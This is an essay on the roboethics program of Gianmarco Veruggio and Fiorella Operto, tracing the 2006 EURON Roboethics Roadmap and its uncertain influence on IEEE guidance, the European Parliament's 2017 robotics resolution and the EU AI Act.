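# The roboethics program of Fiorella Operto and Gianmarco Veruggio: its influence and its critics

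## What Operto and Veruggio proposed, and the limits they set

Roboethics is an applied ethics for the people who design, manufacture and use robots. The Italian roboticist Gianmarco Veruggio coined the word in 2002 and developed the idea with Fiorella Operto, who had studied philosophy and worked in science communication. They were based at the School of Robotics (Scuola di Robotica), an association in Genoa that promotes robotics in education. The program began with a symposium in Sanremo in 2004. The European Robotics Research Network (EURON) funded a workshop in Genoa in 2006 that produced the program's main text, Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006). The 42-page roadmap covers the ethical problems that robots might raise within about ten years.

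Critics have since called the program too broad, merely descriptive and without binding force. Some of these limits were deliberate, and Operto and Veruggio wrote down in 2006 what they were leaving out and why. Both the praise and the criticism are hard to judge without knowing the program's aims.

### Who did what

Veruggio came to ethics from engineering. *Roboethics* (Veruggio and Operto, 2006), which presented the program to scholars of information ethics, lists his affiliation as Italy's National Research Council and Operto's as the School of Robotics. Operto had already helped launch a series of popular science books and had worked with the Council's robotics department to explain the field to the public. According to Citemos' *Fiorella Operto* (2017), a short curriculum vitae, she co-founded the School in 2000, later became its president, and worked with Veruggio in 2004 to promote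 roboethics.

"Promote" may understate her part. She co-wrote the founding paper, and in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, a joint interview with Veruggio about five years after Sanremo, she counted herself among the symposium's organizers. Nobody can tell from the joint texts which of the two first had a given idea. Much of their 2006 paper matches the Roadmap word for word, and also matches a conference paper that Veruggio published alone in the same month. Veruggio clearly coined the word "roboethics" and coordinated the Roadmap. Operto's other work was in teaching, for which euRobotics chiefly remembers her in *Fiorella Operto (1949-2026)*, an appreciation dated 1 June 2026. Under her guidance, euRobotics wrote, the School became a reference point for teachers, researchers and policymakers.

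### From Sanremo to Genoa

Veruggio dated the word "roboethics" to 2002, both in the Roadmap and in his solo conference paper, *The EURON Roboethics Roadmap*. The word entered public use at Sanremo. Roboticists had discussed ethics before then. The Roadmap lists, among earlier events, a workshop on humanoid robots in Tokyo in 2001 and a contribution on "Techno-Ethics" by the theologian José María Galván at a robotics conference in 2002. So the founders contributed a name and an organized effort behind it. Veruggio liked the name because it recalled "bioethics", and also because of the old principle that naming a thing gives it reality.

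The School organized the Sanremo symposium with a robotics laboratory at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. For two days, philosophers, jurists, sociologists and anthropologists met roboticists at Villa Nobel. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist who took part, later divided the roboticists into three groups by their attitudes to ethics. Some thought their work strictly technical and felt no moral responsibility for it. Others cared about short-term questions of good and bad use, such as how robots should help elderly people. The third group asked long-term questions, by which Cerqui meant issues like the digital divide between rich and poor countries, not machines with minds of their own.

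In 2005, EURON agreed to fund a workshop, or "atelier", on roboethics. In *The Birth of Roboethics*, Veruggio (2005) expected it to take place in Rome that October and to define, among other things, a "Rosetta Stone" of ethical guidelines adjusted to different cultures and religions. The workshop met instead in Genoa, from 27 February to 3 March 2006. The organizers chose participants for their earlier work on roboethics, their cross-cultural attitude and their interest in applied ethics, and asked each for a major contribution in their own field. More than 50 scientists and technologists contributed to the Roadmap. It does not include a Rosetta Stone and expresses only the hope that the study will be "a useful aid" where cultures differ.

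The Roadmap exists in several releases. The one quoted here is release 1.1, which is dated July 2006 and marked "restricted circulation", though it is still labeled 1.0 in places. Release 1.2 was in circulation by 2007.

### Why start before anything had gone wrong

Veruggio argued in the Roadmap that roboticists should open a debate on the ethics of their research before a terrible event forced them to. He wrote that researchers in nuclear physics, bioengineering and computer science had all faced such questions only under pressure, either from "dramatic and troubling events" or from a worried public. In many countries people then demanded that the research be stopped or strictly controlled. He saw robotics becoming a science of the same rank, and the public had begun to ask whether robots could be dangerous.

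The argument has little historical support. In the 2005 version Veruggio named only nuclear physics and genetic engineering; the 2006 version added computer science. A later chapter of the Roadmap mentions Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and the use of biotechnology in human reproduction, but gives no comparable event for computer science. The contributors also conceded that robotics had "not yet been affected by practical ethical cases". That was why they started early, but it also meant that they worked largely from forecasts, with few actual harms to check their list of problems against.

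There is some reason to suspect the profession of protecting its own interests here. The Roadmap endorses precaution but adds, in the words of the philosopher Guglielmo Tamburrini, that it "should not produce paralysis of science and technology". In the interview with Operto, Veruggio worried that legends about rebellious robots could lead people to obstruct research. But he also said that economic and political forces drive robotics, and that to abstain from choosing is to favor the strongest, which would mean development in the interests of multinational corporations. The aim was to develop the ethics of robotics alongside robotics and so influence its direction. That aim went well beyond public relations, but a list of topics could not achieve it alone.

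### Ten years, human beings and an open list

Veruggio and the other contributors limited the Roadmap to about a decade, because they thought they could infer developments over that period from the robotics of the day. They called it premature to deal with consciousness, free will, a sense of dignity or emotions in robots. For the same reason, they did not address whether people should treat robots as slaves or give them rights. In the interview, Veruggio said more bluntly that human beings everywhere should have their rights before anyone discusses the rights of robots.

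The ten-year limit excluded machine minds, which fits awkwardly with the Roadmap's opening pages, where robots are "the first alien intelligence" that humanity will meet. The limit still covered unpredictable machines. The contributors expected robots that learn from experience, and they inferred that such robots would sometimes behave in ways their designers could not predict. They thought this likely within a few years.

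The contributors studied the human ethics of designers, manufacturers and users, and left out what they called the robot's own "artificial ethics". In 2006 they explained that military robots, terrorism and implants in the human body were pressing enough to need an investigation of their own. They allowed that robots might one day be moral entities, and described the exclusion as a decision for the first release. They also thought that without the "deep rooting" of roboethics in society, nobody would have the basis for building an artificial ethics into robots' control systems.

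Veruggio gave a stronger reason in *Model behaviour*, a short magazine article. He argued that ethics requires a person with free will and the freedom to act, and that robots have neither. In the interview he proposed marking the difference with a star, so that humans have intelligence and robots have intelligence*. If the robot's ethics is merely less urgent, a later release of the Roadmap could take it up once machines had improved. But if ethics requires free will, improved machines would still have no ethics unless they acquired free will. The Roadmap commits its contributors only to the weaker claim that the robot's ethics is less urgent.

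The contributors called the Roadmap an "open work", a directory of topics and issues for others to correct and extend. They wanted parliaments, universities, laboratories, ethics committees, professional bodies, industry, schools and the mass media to join in. The Roadmap was not a survey of the state of the art, because robotics was changing too quickly and other bodies were already mapping it. Nor was it a list of questions and answers, because there were "no easy answers". It included general principles for roboethics to follow, from human dignity to responsibility towards the biosphere, but it could not be a declaration of principles, because the people at the workshop were not an institutional committee "entitled to draw" one.

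Veruggio applied the same reasoning to the ethical charter for robots that the South Korean government was reported to be drafting. He called it an important step but expected it to take a long time, because a charter has to contain answers and roboethics was still identifying the real questions. The Roadmap was therefore deliberately descriptive. Whether that was wise is less clear, since a list of open questions gets results only if somebody with more authority takes them up.

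### Roboethics, robot ethics and machine ethics

Roboethics, as Operto and Veruggio use the term, is about the conduct of the people who design, manufacture and use robots. Robot ethics is the wider academic study of the moral questions robots raise, including how robots should behave and how people should treat them. Machine ethics is the study of how to make machines act on moral rules or reasons. For example, a company deciding whether it should sell a robot babysitter faces a question of roboethics. Its engineers face a question of machine ethics when they decide how to program the robot to weigh a child's privacy against the child's safety. Both questions belong to robot ethics.

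Older texts, including Veruggio's, do not always follow this usage. In the interview, he used "robot-ethics" narrowly, for a rival school that studied technical safety procedures to build into robots. A few years later, in *Roboethics* (2012), he found at least three meanings in the phrase, including the philosophical study of the ethical issues that robotics raises and a morality that robots would freely choose for themselves.

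### How the Roadmap is built

The Roadmap devotes most of its first 25 pages to moral theories, types of professional code, international charters, ethics institutes and the question of what a robot is, before it turns to the robots themselves. In the interview Operto defended this emphasis, saying that roboethics "was not born without parents" and that computer ethics and bioethics had already studied many of its problems, such as addiction to technology, the digital divide and the accountability of artificial systems.

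The rest catalogues eight fields of robotics. Each has a description followed by benefits, problems and recommendations, nearly all as short bullet points. The table gives one problem and one recommendation from each field.

| Field | A problem | A recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | Unpredictable behavior | Study international technical and legal rules for commercial robots |
| Advanced production systems (factory robots) | Lost jobs | Welfare policies to help workers retrain |
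| Robot servants and intelligent homes | Psychological effects on people in robotized surroundings | Monitor the mental health of lonely people in such homes |
| Network robotics (robots connected to the internet and to each other) | Vulnerability to hackers | Update international fault-tolerance standards |
| Outdoor robotics (land, sea, air and space) | Overexploitation of the planet | Research by environmental organizations on the effects on nature |
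| Health care and quality of life | Fatal breakdowns of surgical robots | A joint committee with bioethicists |
| Military robotics | Liability for misbehavior or crimes | Working groups on compliance with international rules |
| Edutainment (education, toys, entertainment and art) | Children confusing the real and the imaginary | Monitoring by psychologists |

The contributors took these divisions, with few changes, from EURON's roadmap for robotics research. This made the catalogue easy for roboticists to navigate, but it scattered the moral problems across the divisions. Unpredictable behavior appears under humanoids, homes, networks and the military, and liability appears under three of those four. The contributors never treat either problem as a single subject.

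The entry on factory robots is typical. It uses the international standard definition of an industrial robot: an automatically controlled, reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator. These robots weld, paint, assemble and inspect, and their sales rose 17% from 2003 to 2004. The entry lists three benefits: faster and more precise production, the ability to make highly miniaturized devices, and the replacement of people in "dangerous, heavy, de-humanising jobs". It also identifies two problems, job losses and technical dependability. In response, it recommends welfare policies to help workers move into other work and education programs to create new skills.

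The argument ends there. The contributors did not estimate how many jobs would be lost, or ask who should pay for retraining and whether it works. Neither recommendation deals with dependability and, more strangely, neither is addressed to the designers, manufacturers and users whose ethics the Roadmap was supposed to be about. The entry leaves lost jobs to governments and schools, so an engineer at a robot company could agree with all of it without doing anything differently. The entry on humanoids comes closer to that engineer's work, with safety recommendations such as a recorder like an aircraft's black box.

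## The spread of roboethics in robotics research and at the IEEE

Nobody had to act on the Roadmap, so the program's influence depended on who chose to take it up. An early adopter was the Robotics and Automation Society of the IEEE (Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers), an international professional body that also writes technical standards. The society gave roboethics a committee, a regular workshop and an issue of its magazine. There is a strong case that the program influenced the society, but a much weaker one that it influenced *Ethically Aligned Design*, the guidance on AI and autonomous systems that the IEEE's standards association began to publish in 2016.

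### A committee and its workshops

According to Veruggio, the Sanremo symposium led to a proposal for a technical committee on roboethics, and the society set one up the same year, 2004. The committee was to give the society a framework for analyzing the ethical implications of robotics research and to support "shared tools" for managing ethical issues.

The committee's founding co-chairs were Paolo Dario, Ronald Arkin and Kazuo Tanie, according to its own list, which the philosopher Rafael Capurro (2011) reproduced in *The Quest for Roboethics*, a survey of the field. Veruggio became a co-chair later. Still, the committee came out of the same circle as the program. Dario worked at the school in Pisa whose robotics laboratory had helped to organize Sanremo, and he had already collaborated with the theologian Galván on "techno-ethics".

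From 2005 the committee held a workshop every two years at the society's main conference, the International Conference on Robotics and Automation. The IEEE RAS Technical Committee on Roboethics' *Call for papers* (2011) lists four workshops and names Veruggio as corresponding co-chair of the last. According to *Outreach initiative*, a web history of roboethics by the IRI, a robotics institute in Barcelona, Arkin spoke at the first workshop on robots and warfare, Dario on the ethics of research into hybrid bionic systems, and Atsuo Takanishi, a later co-chair, on how people in Japan and Europe perceive robots. Veruggio presented the Roadmap at the second workshop, in Rome in 2007.

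Later meetings went beyond the Roadmap. The 2009 workshop in Kobe took up technical dependability, which the Roadmap had left open for factory robots. The organizers of the 2011 meeting in Shanghai hoped to develop rules for "roboethical quality insurance" that would prevent unethical uses of robots. Their list of topics began with algorithms for moral behavior, which the Roadmap had deliberately left out.

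### The magazine and the handbook

In March 2011 Veruggio, Jorge Solis and Machiel Van der Loos edited a special issue of the society's magazine, the first on roboethics. They reported receiving many submissions. One article described DustCart, a trial in which autonomous robots collected rubbish bags in a small Italian town, and discussed the legal and social questions it raised. Others covered robot carers for children and elderly people, and crimes that someone could commit by remote control from another country. Operto contributed a short history of roboethics.

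In the same issue, Łichocki, Kahn and Billard (2011) surveyed the ethical literature on robotics and took their account of how roboethics began from Veruggio. They traced it to two events, the Roadmap and a 2004 declaration in Fukuoka, Japan, about what next-generation robots should contribute to society. The citation is evidence of Veruggio's influence, but weaker evidence because he had edited the issue.

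The first edition of the *Springer Handbook of Robotics* (2008), a standard reference work, included a chapter on roboethics by Veruggio and Operto. They revised the chapter with the roboticist George Bekey for the second edition (2016). The handbook may have mattered more than the workshops, because engineers who would not attend an ethics session still consult it.

By about 2009, Veruggio thought roboethics had become a subject of authoritative discussion. In an interview that he and Operto gave for *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems* (2010), he cited the IEEE committee and "many books" as signs of this. But he co-chaired the committee, co-edited the special issue and co-wrote the handbook chapters. These show that the profession gave the founders a platform, but they are weaker evidence that other roboticists adopted the founders' ideas.

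There is some evidence that others drew on the roboethics program. A page hosted by Georgia Tech, written from inside the robotics community, offers the Roadmap as "some evidence of progress" on ethical questions. The Barcelona institute's history credits Veruggio with coining the word "roboethics" and treats Sanremo as the start of the subject's "official history". It divides the field into the ethics of the people who deploy robots, machine ethics, and a speculative "robot's ethics", much as Veruggio and his fellow editors had done in 2011. It also sorts researchers by the three attitudes to ethics that Cerqui had found at Sanremo.

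Changes in what roboticists do are harder to find. The committee's web page, the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robot Ethics*, lists its activities around 2013 as workshops, publications, talks and circulating news about further workshops. It does not list the "shared tools" that the committee had promised.

### From "roboethics" to "robot ethics"

By then the committee had changed its name. It was still the Technical Committee on Roboethics when it invited papers for the Shanghai workshop in February 2011. In December 2013, *What Is Robot Ethics?*, a magazine article by Matthias Scheutz (2013), called it the Technical Committee on Robot Ethics. Scheutz had organized the Shanghai workshop with Veruggio and Solis, so the new name does not mean that outsiders had taken over the committee.

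The exact date of the name change is uncertain. In May 2012, leaders of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society approved three new technical committees and rejected a fourth, but the minutes of the meeting don't mention a new name for the roboethics committee (IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, 2012). Usage had already been loose for years. Bekey (2010), in *Ethical and Legal Aspects of Unmanned Systems*, called it a "Committee on Robot Ethics", and the committee's own early scope statement included developing "the robot-ethics concept".

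The reason is also uncertain, but a shift in subject would explain it. In the 2011 special issue, Veruggio and his co-editors had reserved "robot ethics" for the code of conduct that designers build into a machine. Scheutz's main example was about such a code. An elderly person in agonizing pain asks a robot caregiver for medication. The robot is required to consult a human supervisor before giving any, but repeated attempts to reach the supervisor fail, so it has to either leave the person in pain or break the rule. Scheutz wanted researchers to study how people judge such cases and to build robots that could reason about them. A committee with that agenda was working on more than "roboethics" as Veruggio had defined it. Its members may also simply have preferred the plainer English phrase.

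The committee that the program had helped to create survived under a name that Veruggio had reserved for something else. Its members still dated it to 2004, described it on the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society's *Robot Ethics* page as "in its third generation", and counted the 2011 special issue among the work of former and current co-chairs.

### How the IEEE made Ethically Aligned Design

In April 2016 IEEE launched a separate project, the Global Initiative on Ethics of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems. Each volunteer committee took a subject, such as law, personal data or autonomous weapons, and listed issues with a "candidate recommendation" for each. IEEE then asked the public for comments.

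IEEE published the first version of *Ethically Aligned Design* in December 2016. More than 100 experts had written its eight sections, which covered over 80 issues, and readers sent more than 200 pages of feedback. A second version followed in 2017, with five new sections, over 120 issues and more than 250 contributors, including new members from China, Japan, South Korea, India and Brazil. The first full edition, published in 2019, left out three chapters that were not ready in time, including those on autonomous weapons and artificial general intelligence (AI that would match people across most kinds of task).

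Members of the initiative could also propose technical standards. By the end of 2017, IEEE had approved eleven standards projects, numbered P7000 to P7010. P7000 sets out a process for engineers to look for ethical problems from the start of a design. Others deal with transparency, data privacy, algorithmic bias and the ability of machines to fail safely.

### Looking for the Roadmap in it

The first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* does not name Veruggio or Operto among its officers, executive committee members or committee chairs. Its introduction and executive summary mention neither them nor the word "roboethics". The 2016 version does not mention them where it explains who was behind the initiative and why. In the second version's chapter on ethical traditions, *Classical Ethics in A/IS*, the first few reading lists include three works by Capurro and none by Veruggio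 or Operto. *Ethically Aligned Design* is nearly 300 pages long, so its references could still cite them. But writers usually acknowledge a large debt near the front, and there the contributors called their work "a one-of-a-kind treatise".

The indirect evidence is better. Raja Chatila, who chaired the initiative, certainly knew of roboethics. He was a past president of the Robotics and Automation Society, the part of the IEEE where roboethics had been on the program since 2005. In January 2017 Grinbaum, Chatila and colleagues (2017) summarized the advice of a French commission on research ethics, and opened with a short history of the field. It runs from the Roadmap and the 2004 committee through the 2011 special issue to the IEEE initiative, but they did not claim that one step led to the next. They also dated the Roadmap's workshop to 2002, four years too early, so they may not have consulted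 the Roadmap while writing.

Alan Winfield, a roboticist who co-chaired the initiative's committee on general principles, also acknowledged the Roadmap. In *Ethically Aligned Design*, a blog post named after the document, Winfield (2016) welcomed the IEEE's international reach and remarked that most earlier ethics initiatives had been national, "with the notable exception of the 2006 EURON roboethics roadmap". However, he described a different text, the principles of robotics that two British research councils had sponsored, as a "modest but influential predecessor" of the IEEE's work.

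Two other committee chairs had written for the 2006 journal issue that carried Veruggio and Operto's founding paper, though neither was a follower of theirs. Peter Asaro, who led the work on autonomous weapons, argued there that robot ethics should also cover the ethical systems built into robots and the way people treat them. John Sullins, who co-led the work on machines and emotion, argued that a robot could be a moral agent without being a person, which Veruggio denied.

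Similar content doesn't establish that the program influenced the IEEE's guidance. The Roadmap's black box for humanoid robots resembles the event data recorder that the IEEE's transparency project, P7001, suggests for self-driving cars, but flight recorders could have inspired both. Most likely, the program helped make ethics a normal subject in the society that Chatila had led, and the initiative's members then wrote their guidance largely from other materials.

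### What the IEEE added

The IEEE's volunteers were more willing to declare principles than the Roadmap's contributors had been. The first edition has eight general principles, most of them instructions to specific groups. For example, creators must guard against misuse, and operators must have the knowledge and skill needed for safe operation. However, the edition carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily the IEEE's official position.

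The standards projects were a larger advance. P7009, the project on fail-safe design, was meant to give engineers procedures for testing how safely a machine fails, grading it from weak to strong, and certifying the result. An engineer can use such a procedure to find that a particular machine falls short. The Roadmap had no such procedures, and its contributors had no standards body behind them. The IEEE has its own, which published IEEE 7000 as a finished standard in 2021.

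The IEEE's volunteers also dropped the requirement that the machine have a body. Their subject was "autonomous and intelligent systems", which includes both robot nurses and software that screens job applicants. This added problems such as biased training data, as well as one that the Roadmap had set aside, how to build a community's moral norms into a machine. The 2016 version also warned, in a section on artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, that safety might be difficult to add to highly capable systems later.

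### Responsible robotics

Once governments took an interest in AI, the founders' term "roboethics" had more competition. *Machine Ethics*, a survey of the design and governance of ethical AI, counts more than 20 countries and groupings that announced AI strategies after Canada did so in early 2017. It calls the field "Robot and AI ethics" and says it was once the niche concern of a few engineers, philosophers and academic lawyers. The Barcelona institute still uses "roboethics" but treats "robot ethics" as a synonym, which drops the distinction Veruggio had drawn.

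In 2023 a seminar at Dagstuhl, a German center for computer science, led to a new roadmap, this time for "responsible robotics". Its contributors recalled that the word "roboethics" was two decades old and that EURON had published a roadmap on it, which they dated to 2007. They cited this as proof that ethical questions were not new to roboticists. Their own list of those whose interests robotics should consider includes whole societies, the natural environment and animals.

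## Roboethics in European Union policy, and the question of binding force

In European Union policy, at least one author explicitly acknowledged the influence of roboethics, whereas any influence on the IEEE's guidance has to be inferred. The European Parliament's Committee on Legal Affairs set up a working group on civil law rules for robots in 2015, and the group delivered a draft report in May 2016. That October, Nathalie Nevejans credited Veruggio with the name "roboethics" in *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (2016), a study for the same committee. She cited the Roadmap and the handbook chapter by Veruggio and Operto, and listed Sanremo and the later workshops as steps in the subject's history.

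Nevejans, a legal scholar, also took over the program's target. She wanted ethical standards for the designers, producers and users of robots, and told readers not to confuse these with machine ethics, because even autonomous robots could not make moral decisions. She relied on the handbook chapter for the origin of the word, which suggests that the handbook did reach people who had never been to a roboethics workshop. (Like Chatila and his co-authors, she misdated the EURON workshop to 2002.)

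### Nevejans's roboethical principles

Unlike the Roadmap's contributors, Nevejans then turned headings into rules. She proposed nine "roboethical principles": protection from harm, the right to refuse care by a robot, liberty, privacy, control of personal data, protection from manipulation, the preservation of social ties, equal access to robots, and limits on human enhancement.

The right to refuse care is based on human dignity, which the first article of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights declares inviolable. Nevejans argued that an affront to dignity does not require actual harm. If an elderly man cannot bear to have a robot feed him, his carers would therefore violate his dignity by overriding his refusal, even if the robot does him no physical harm. They should also ask for his consent before the robot starts. In her discussion of privacy, Nevejans added that this consent must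 come from the man himself, not from the relatives who installed the machine. The Roadmap lists "Informed Consent" but does not specify who should give it.

Her principle of liberty is harder to apply. A robot might keep an alcoholic from drinking, or a runaway child from leaving the house, for that person's own good. Nevejans found it difficult to accept that a machine should restrict anybody, so she proposed that a human should always be able to make a robot obey. Before obeying a dangerous order, the robot should give a warning suited to the person's age and understanding. It should be able to refuse an order that could endanger third parties. Taken literally, her principle lets the runaway child order the robot to open the door. It also requires a machine that can distinguish a danger to its user from a danger to a bystander, so an engineer who followed it would need some of the machine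 ethics that Nevejans had set aside as theoretical.

Nevejans proposed the principle of equal access because she feared a "robotics divide" between people who could afford an assistance robot and people who could not. She suggested tax incentives and a mixed public and private insurance scheme, and based the principle on the EU Charter's articles on equality and health care. Six of her nine principles rest on dignity or on a specific provision of European law. She named no provision for the other three, which concern manipulation, social ties and enhancement, so a court would have less law to apply in those areas.

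### What Parliament adopted

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* on 16 February 2017. Parliament cannot propose EU legislation itself, so it asked the European Commission to propose a directive. Much of the request concerned who should pay when a robot causes damage. Parliament wanted compulsory insurance, backed by a fund for uninsured cases. It also asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause.

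Parliament annexed a Charter on Robotics in four parts. A voluntary code of conduct for engineers treats humans, not robots, as the responsible agents, and encourages research funders to request a risk assessment with every proposal. A second code describes how research ethics committees should work. Under a "licence" for designers, they should build in kill switches, make a robot's decisions traceable and get a favorable opinion from an ethics committee before testing a robot in a real environment. Another licence, for users, includes a rule against modifying a robot to work as a weapon.

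Nevejans is unlikely to have brought roboethics into the resolution, since the charter was already in the draft she assessed. Parliament also ignored much of her advice. She wanted to drop the term "smart robot", which she thought would frighten Europeans, and to remove the words "or influence" from a definition of autonomy as independence from "external control or influence". Parliament kept both, and it left legal personality for robots among the options although she had rejected it. It did omit robot consciousness, which she had called a mistake to mention, from the final recital on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. The resolution's preamble cites a different study, on cyber-physical systems, from Parliament's own technology assessment panel.

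### From the Roadmap to the AI Act

The Roadmap's most concrete advice is in its entry on humanoids, where Veruggio and the other contributors proposed that working groups in standards committees study technical and legal rules for commercial robots. The rules would cover recording, identification, human control, locks against illegal use, and encryption for sensitive data. The first three all have counterparts in the 2017 resolution and in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

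| | Roadmap (2006) | Resolution (2017) | AI Act, as amended in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | A recorder like an aircraft's black box | A black box for advanced robots that also records the logic behind decisions | Automatic event logs for high-risk AI systems |
| Identification | Identification and serial numbers, as for cars | An EU register for some categories of advanced robot | An EU database of AI systems in certain high-risk uses |
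| Human control | Operators can limit a robot's autonomy when they cannot guarantee correct behavior | Human control "at all times", with kill switches | Human oversight of high-risk AI systems |
| Legal force | None | None: a request to the Commission and a voluntary charter | Binding, with penalties |

The AI Act's duties depend on whether a system is "high-risk". A system qualifies mainly if it serves a listed purpose, such as recruitment, education or law enforcement, or if it is, or is a safety component of, a regulated product such as a toy or medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main duties for both groups because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products. As of December 2026, neither the logging duty nor the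 oversight duty applies to anyone.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. This is close to the Roadmap's black box, but it applies to software such as a program that sorts job applications as well as to robots. Article 14 requires these systems to be designed so that people can oversee them while they are in use and stop them if necessary. The Roadmap's contributors wanted much the same for operators who could no longer trust their robot.

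Registration has moved furthest from the original idea. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* about the database confirms that only systems in the listed uses need to be registered. Providers don't have to register a robot just because it is a robot, as they might have under Parliament's plan. The law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) explains that the Commission had wanted to drop registration for providers who conclude that their system is exempt from the high-risk rules, but Parliament and the member states refused. The amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, but not the registration duty itself, so providers probably have little to register before December 2027.

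The 2026 amendment took machinery, including industrial robots, out of the AI Act's main high-risk regime, so most of the Act's high-risk provisions no longer apply to it directly. Manufacturers had previously faced overlapping rules from the AI Act and the EU's Machinery Regulation. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendment, describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped. That description is fair as long as the Commission's rules are as strong as the ones they replace.

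Other robots remain under the AI Act, including toys and medical devices whose AI meets the high-risk test. However, the amendment also narrowed that test, so AI that only assists the user or adds convenience no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people or property. A domestic robot that chooses music could therefore escape the high-risk rules, but one that lifts a patient probably could not.

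### Does the likeness show descent?

The devices in the table do not show that Parliament drew on the Roadmap. The Roadmap took the black box from aircraft and the identification number from cars, and anyone in Brussels could have done the same. Parliament itself used cars as its model for robot insurance. It could also have drawn on newer texts, such as the guidelines that a European consortium called RoboLaw published in 2014.

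In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017), Alan Winfield, who had praised the Roadmap the year before, welcomed the code of conduct. He did not mention roboethics, but he named several works that the code resembled, including a British standard on the ethical risks of robots and the 2010 principles of robotics that he had helped to draft, in which humans, not robots, are the responsible agents.

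The lists of principles are better evidence, because two groups are less likely to arrive independently at the same wording than at the idea of a black box. The Roadmap lists thirteen "principles to be followed in Roboethics", which its contributors did not invent. The principles correspond to headings in UNESCO's *Universal Declaration on Bioethics and Human Rights*, which member states adopted in October 2005, four months before the Genoa workshop. Eight are identical to headings in the declaration, including "Benefit and Harm", "Sharing of Benefits" and "Non-Discrimination and Non-Stigmatization", the title of Article 11.

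The other five principles in the Roadmap closely match the declaration's. The Roadmap has "Informed Consent" where the declaration has "Consent", two entries where the declaration has a single heading on privacy and confidentiality, and omits "and health" from "Social responsibility and health". Its "Responsibility towards the Biosphere" corresponds to a heading about the environment, the biosphere and biodiversity. Veruggio cited the declaration in two other places in the Roadmap, but not beside the list. The contributors almost certainly copied the principles from the declaration or one of its drafts.

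Parliament's principles also draw on bioethics. The first four are beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice, which come from a standard medical ethics textbook by Tom Beauchamp and James Childress that is also in the Roadmap's bibliography. Parliament then added a longer list that includes "equality, justice and equity", informed consent and non-stigmatization. From the wording alone, Parliament and the Roadmap's contributors could have drawn on bioethics independently.

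The order of the longer list, by contrast, suggests a link to the Roadmap. Parliament divided the list into two groups. The first, for principles in the EU treaty and the Charter of Fundamental Rights, runs from dignity through equality, non-discrimination and informed consent to privacy. The second, for other principles of EU law, runs from non-stigmatization through autonomy and individual responsibility to social responsibility, with transparency added. Within each group, the shared items follow the Roadmap's order rather than that of UNESCO's final declaration, which puts consent and privacy before equality, and autonomy before non-stigmatization.

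This is not proof, because the EU treaty also names dignity before equality, and a draft of UNESCO's declaration might have had the same order as the Roadmap. But "non-stigmatization" is an odd requirement for robotics engineers, which suggests that the drafters of the resolution took it from an existing list. It seems more likely than not that they worked from the Roadmap's list or a text derived from it. Neither the section on ethical principles nor the charter mentions Veruggio, Operto or roboethics.

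### The objection that nobody had to obey

An engineer could ignore the Roadmap without penalty, and Parliament's charter would not have changed that. Nevejans approved of the charter's direction but called it a "confusion of texts" that was "devoid of legal force". She pointed out that "charter" and "code of conduct" are not legal terms, and that the usual punishment for breaking a voluntary code is exclusion from the group that adopted it. A voluntary code cannot bind outsiders, such as robot buyers, unless a contract includes its terms.

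The four parts of the charter also differed in the legal force they could have. Nevejans thought that the licence for users could serve as a template for a contract, but that the licence for designers had only moral force unless a customer wrote it into an agreement. By putting all four parts under one heading, Parliament risked reducing the legal force of each to that of the charter, which had no special legal status. For example, the ban on turning robots into weapons reads like a law, but the charter provides no penalty for users who break it.

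Nevejans also observed that, unlike most voluntary codes, this one did not come from the industry it was meant for, which she called a first. That was not much of an advantage, because a voluntary code gets most of its authority from the people who agree to follow it.

The Roadmap's contributors knew that ethical commitments differ in binding force. One chapter, taken from a European Commission paper by Kathinka Evers, describes the forms they take, from oaths to laws. It defines a recommendation as "neither legally nor morally binding", while a charter is legal in character and, in principle, backed by sanctions. By these definitions, the Roadmap offered recommendations, and the European Parliament's charter did not qualify as a charter.

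The contributors had said they had no mandate to issue even a declaration of principles, so it is odd to blame them for not issuing rules. They also tried to involve people with more authority. They asked for new safety standards and for privacy legislation covering intelligent homes, and they wanted the European Group on Ethics, which advises the Commission, to take up roboethics. But they asked the standards committees only to "study the possibility" of defining rules.

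A better defense is that debate has to come before law, and in 2006 legislatures had no practical cases to learn from. Nevejans reasoned similarly ten years later. She thought existing law could handle many of the questions robots raised, and that where no binding text yet protected people, an ethical response was the least Europe should consider. But she noted that organizations often use soft law, meaning rules without legal force, to avoid legislation as well as to prepare for it.

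This defense is convincing for 2006, because a law on household robots would have been guesswork then, but less so for the following decade, when the IEEE committee had time to do more than hold workshops and give talks.

### What changed when duties became law

The AI Act assigns duties to specific parties. Providers must build in logging, and member states must set penalties that are "effective, proportionate and dissuasive". The Roadmap had said that "we should provide for" a black box, but it did not specify who was responsible for doing so.

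The binding duties cover only high-risk systems, and a manufacturer who has sold one unit of a high-risk model before the deadline may keep selling that model without meeting them unless its design changes significantly. Applying the law also had to wait for technical standards, the kind of work that the Roadmap's contributors had wanted standards committees to begin in 2006. If the Commission keeps to its timetable, makers of high-risk autonomous machinery will be legally required to provide logging by August 2028, 22 years after the Roadmap recommended it.

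Roboethics contributed little to that duty. Parliament had asked for a directive on robots that dealt mainly with compensation for damage. The AI Act instead regulates software, whether or not it is part of a robot, and deals mainly with what providers must do to make it safe. If the work in Genoa influenced the Act, it probably did so through the 2017 resolution, and the part of the resolution that most resembles the Roadmap is a list of principles that imposed no duty on anyone.

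## Objections to its scope, and its relation to AI ethics and AI safety

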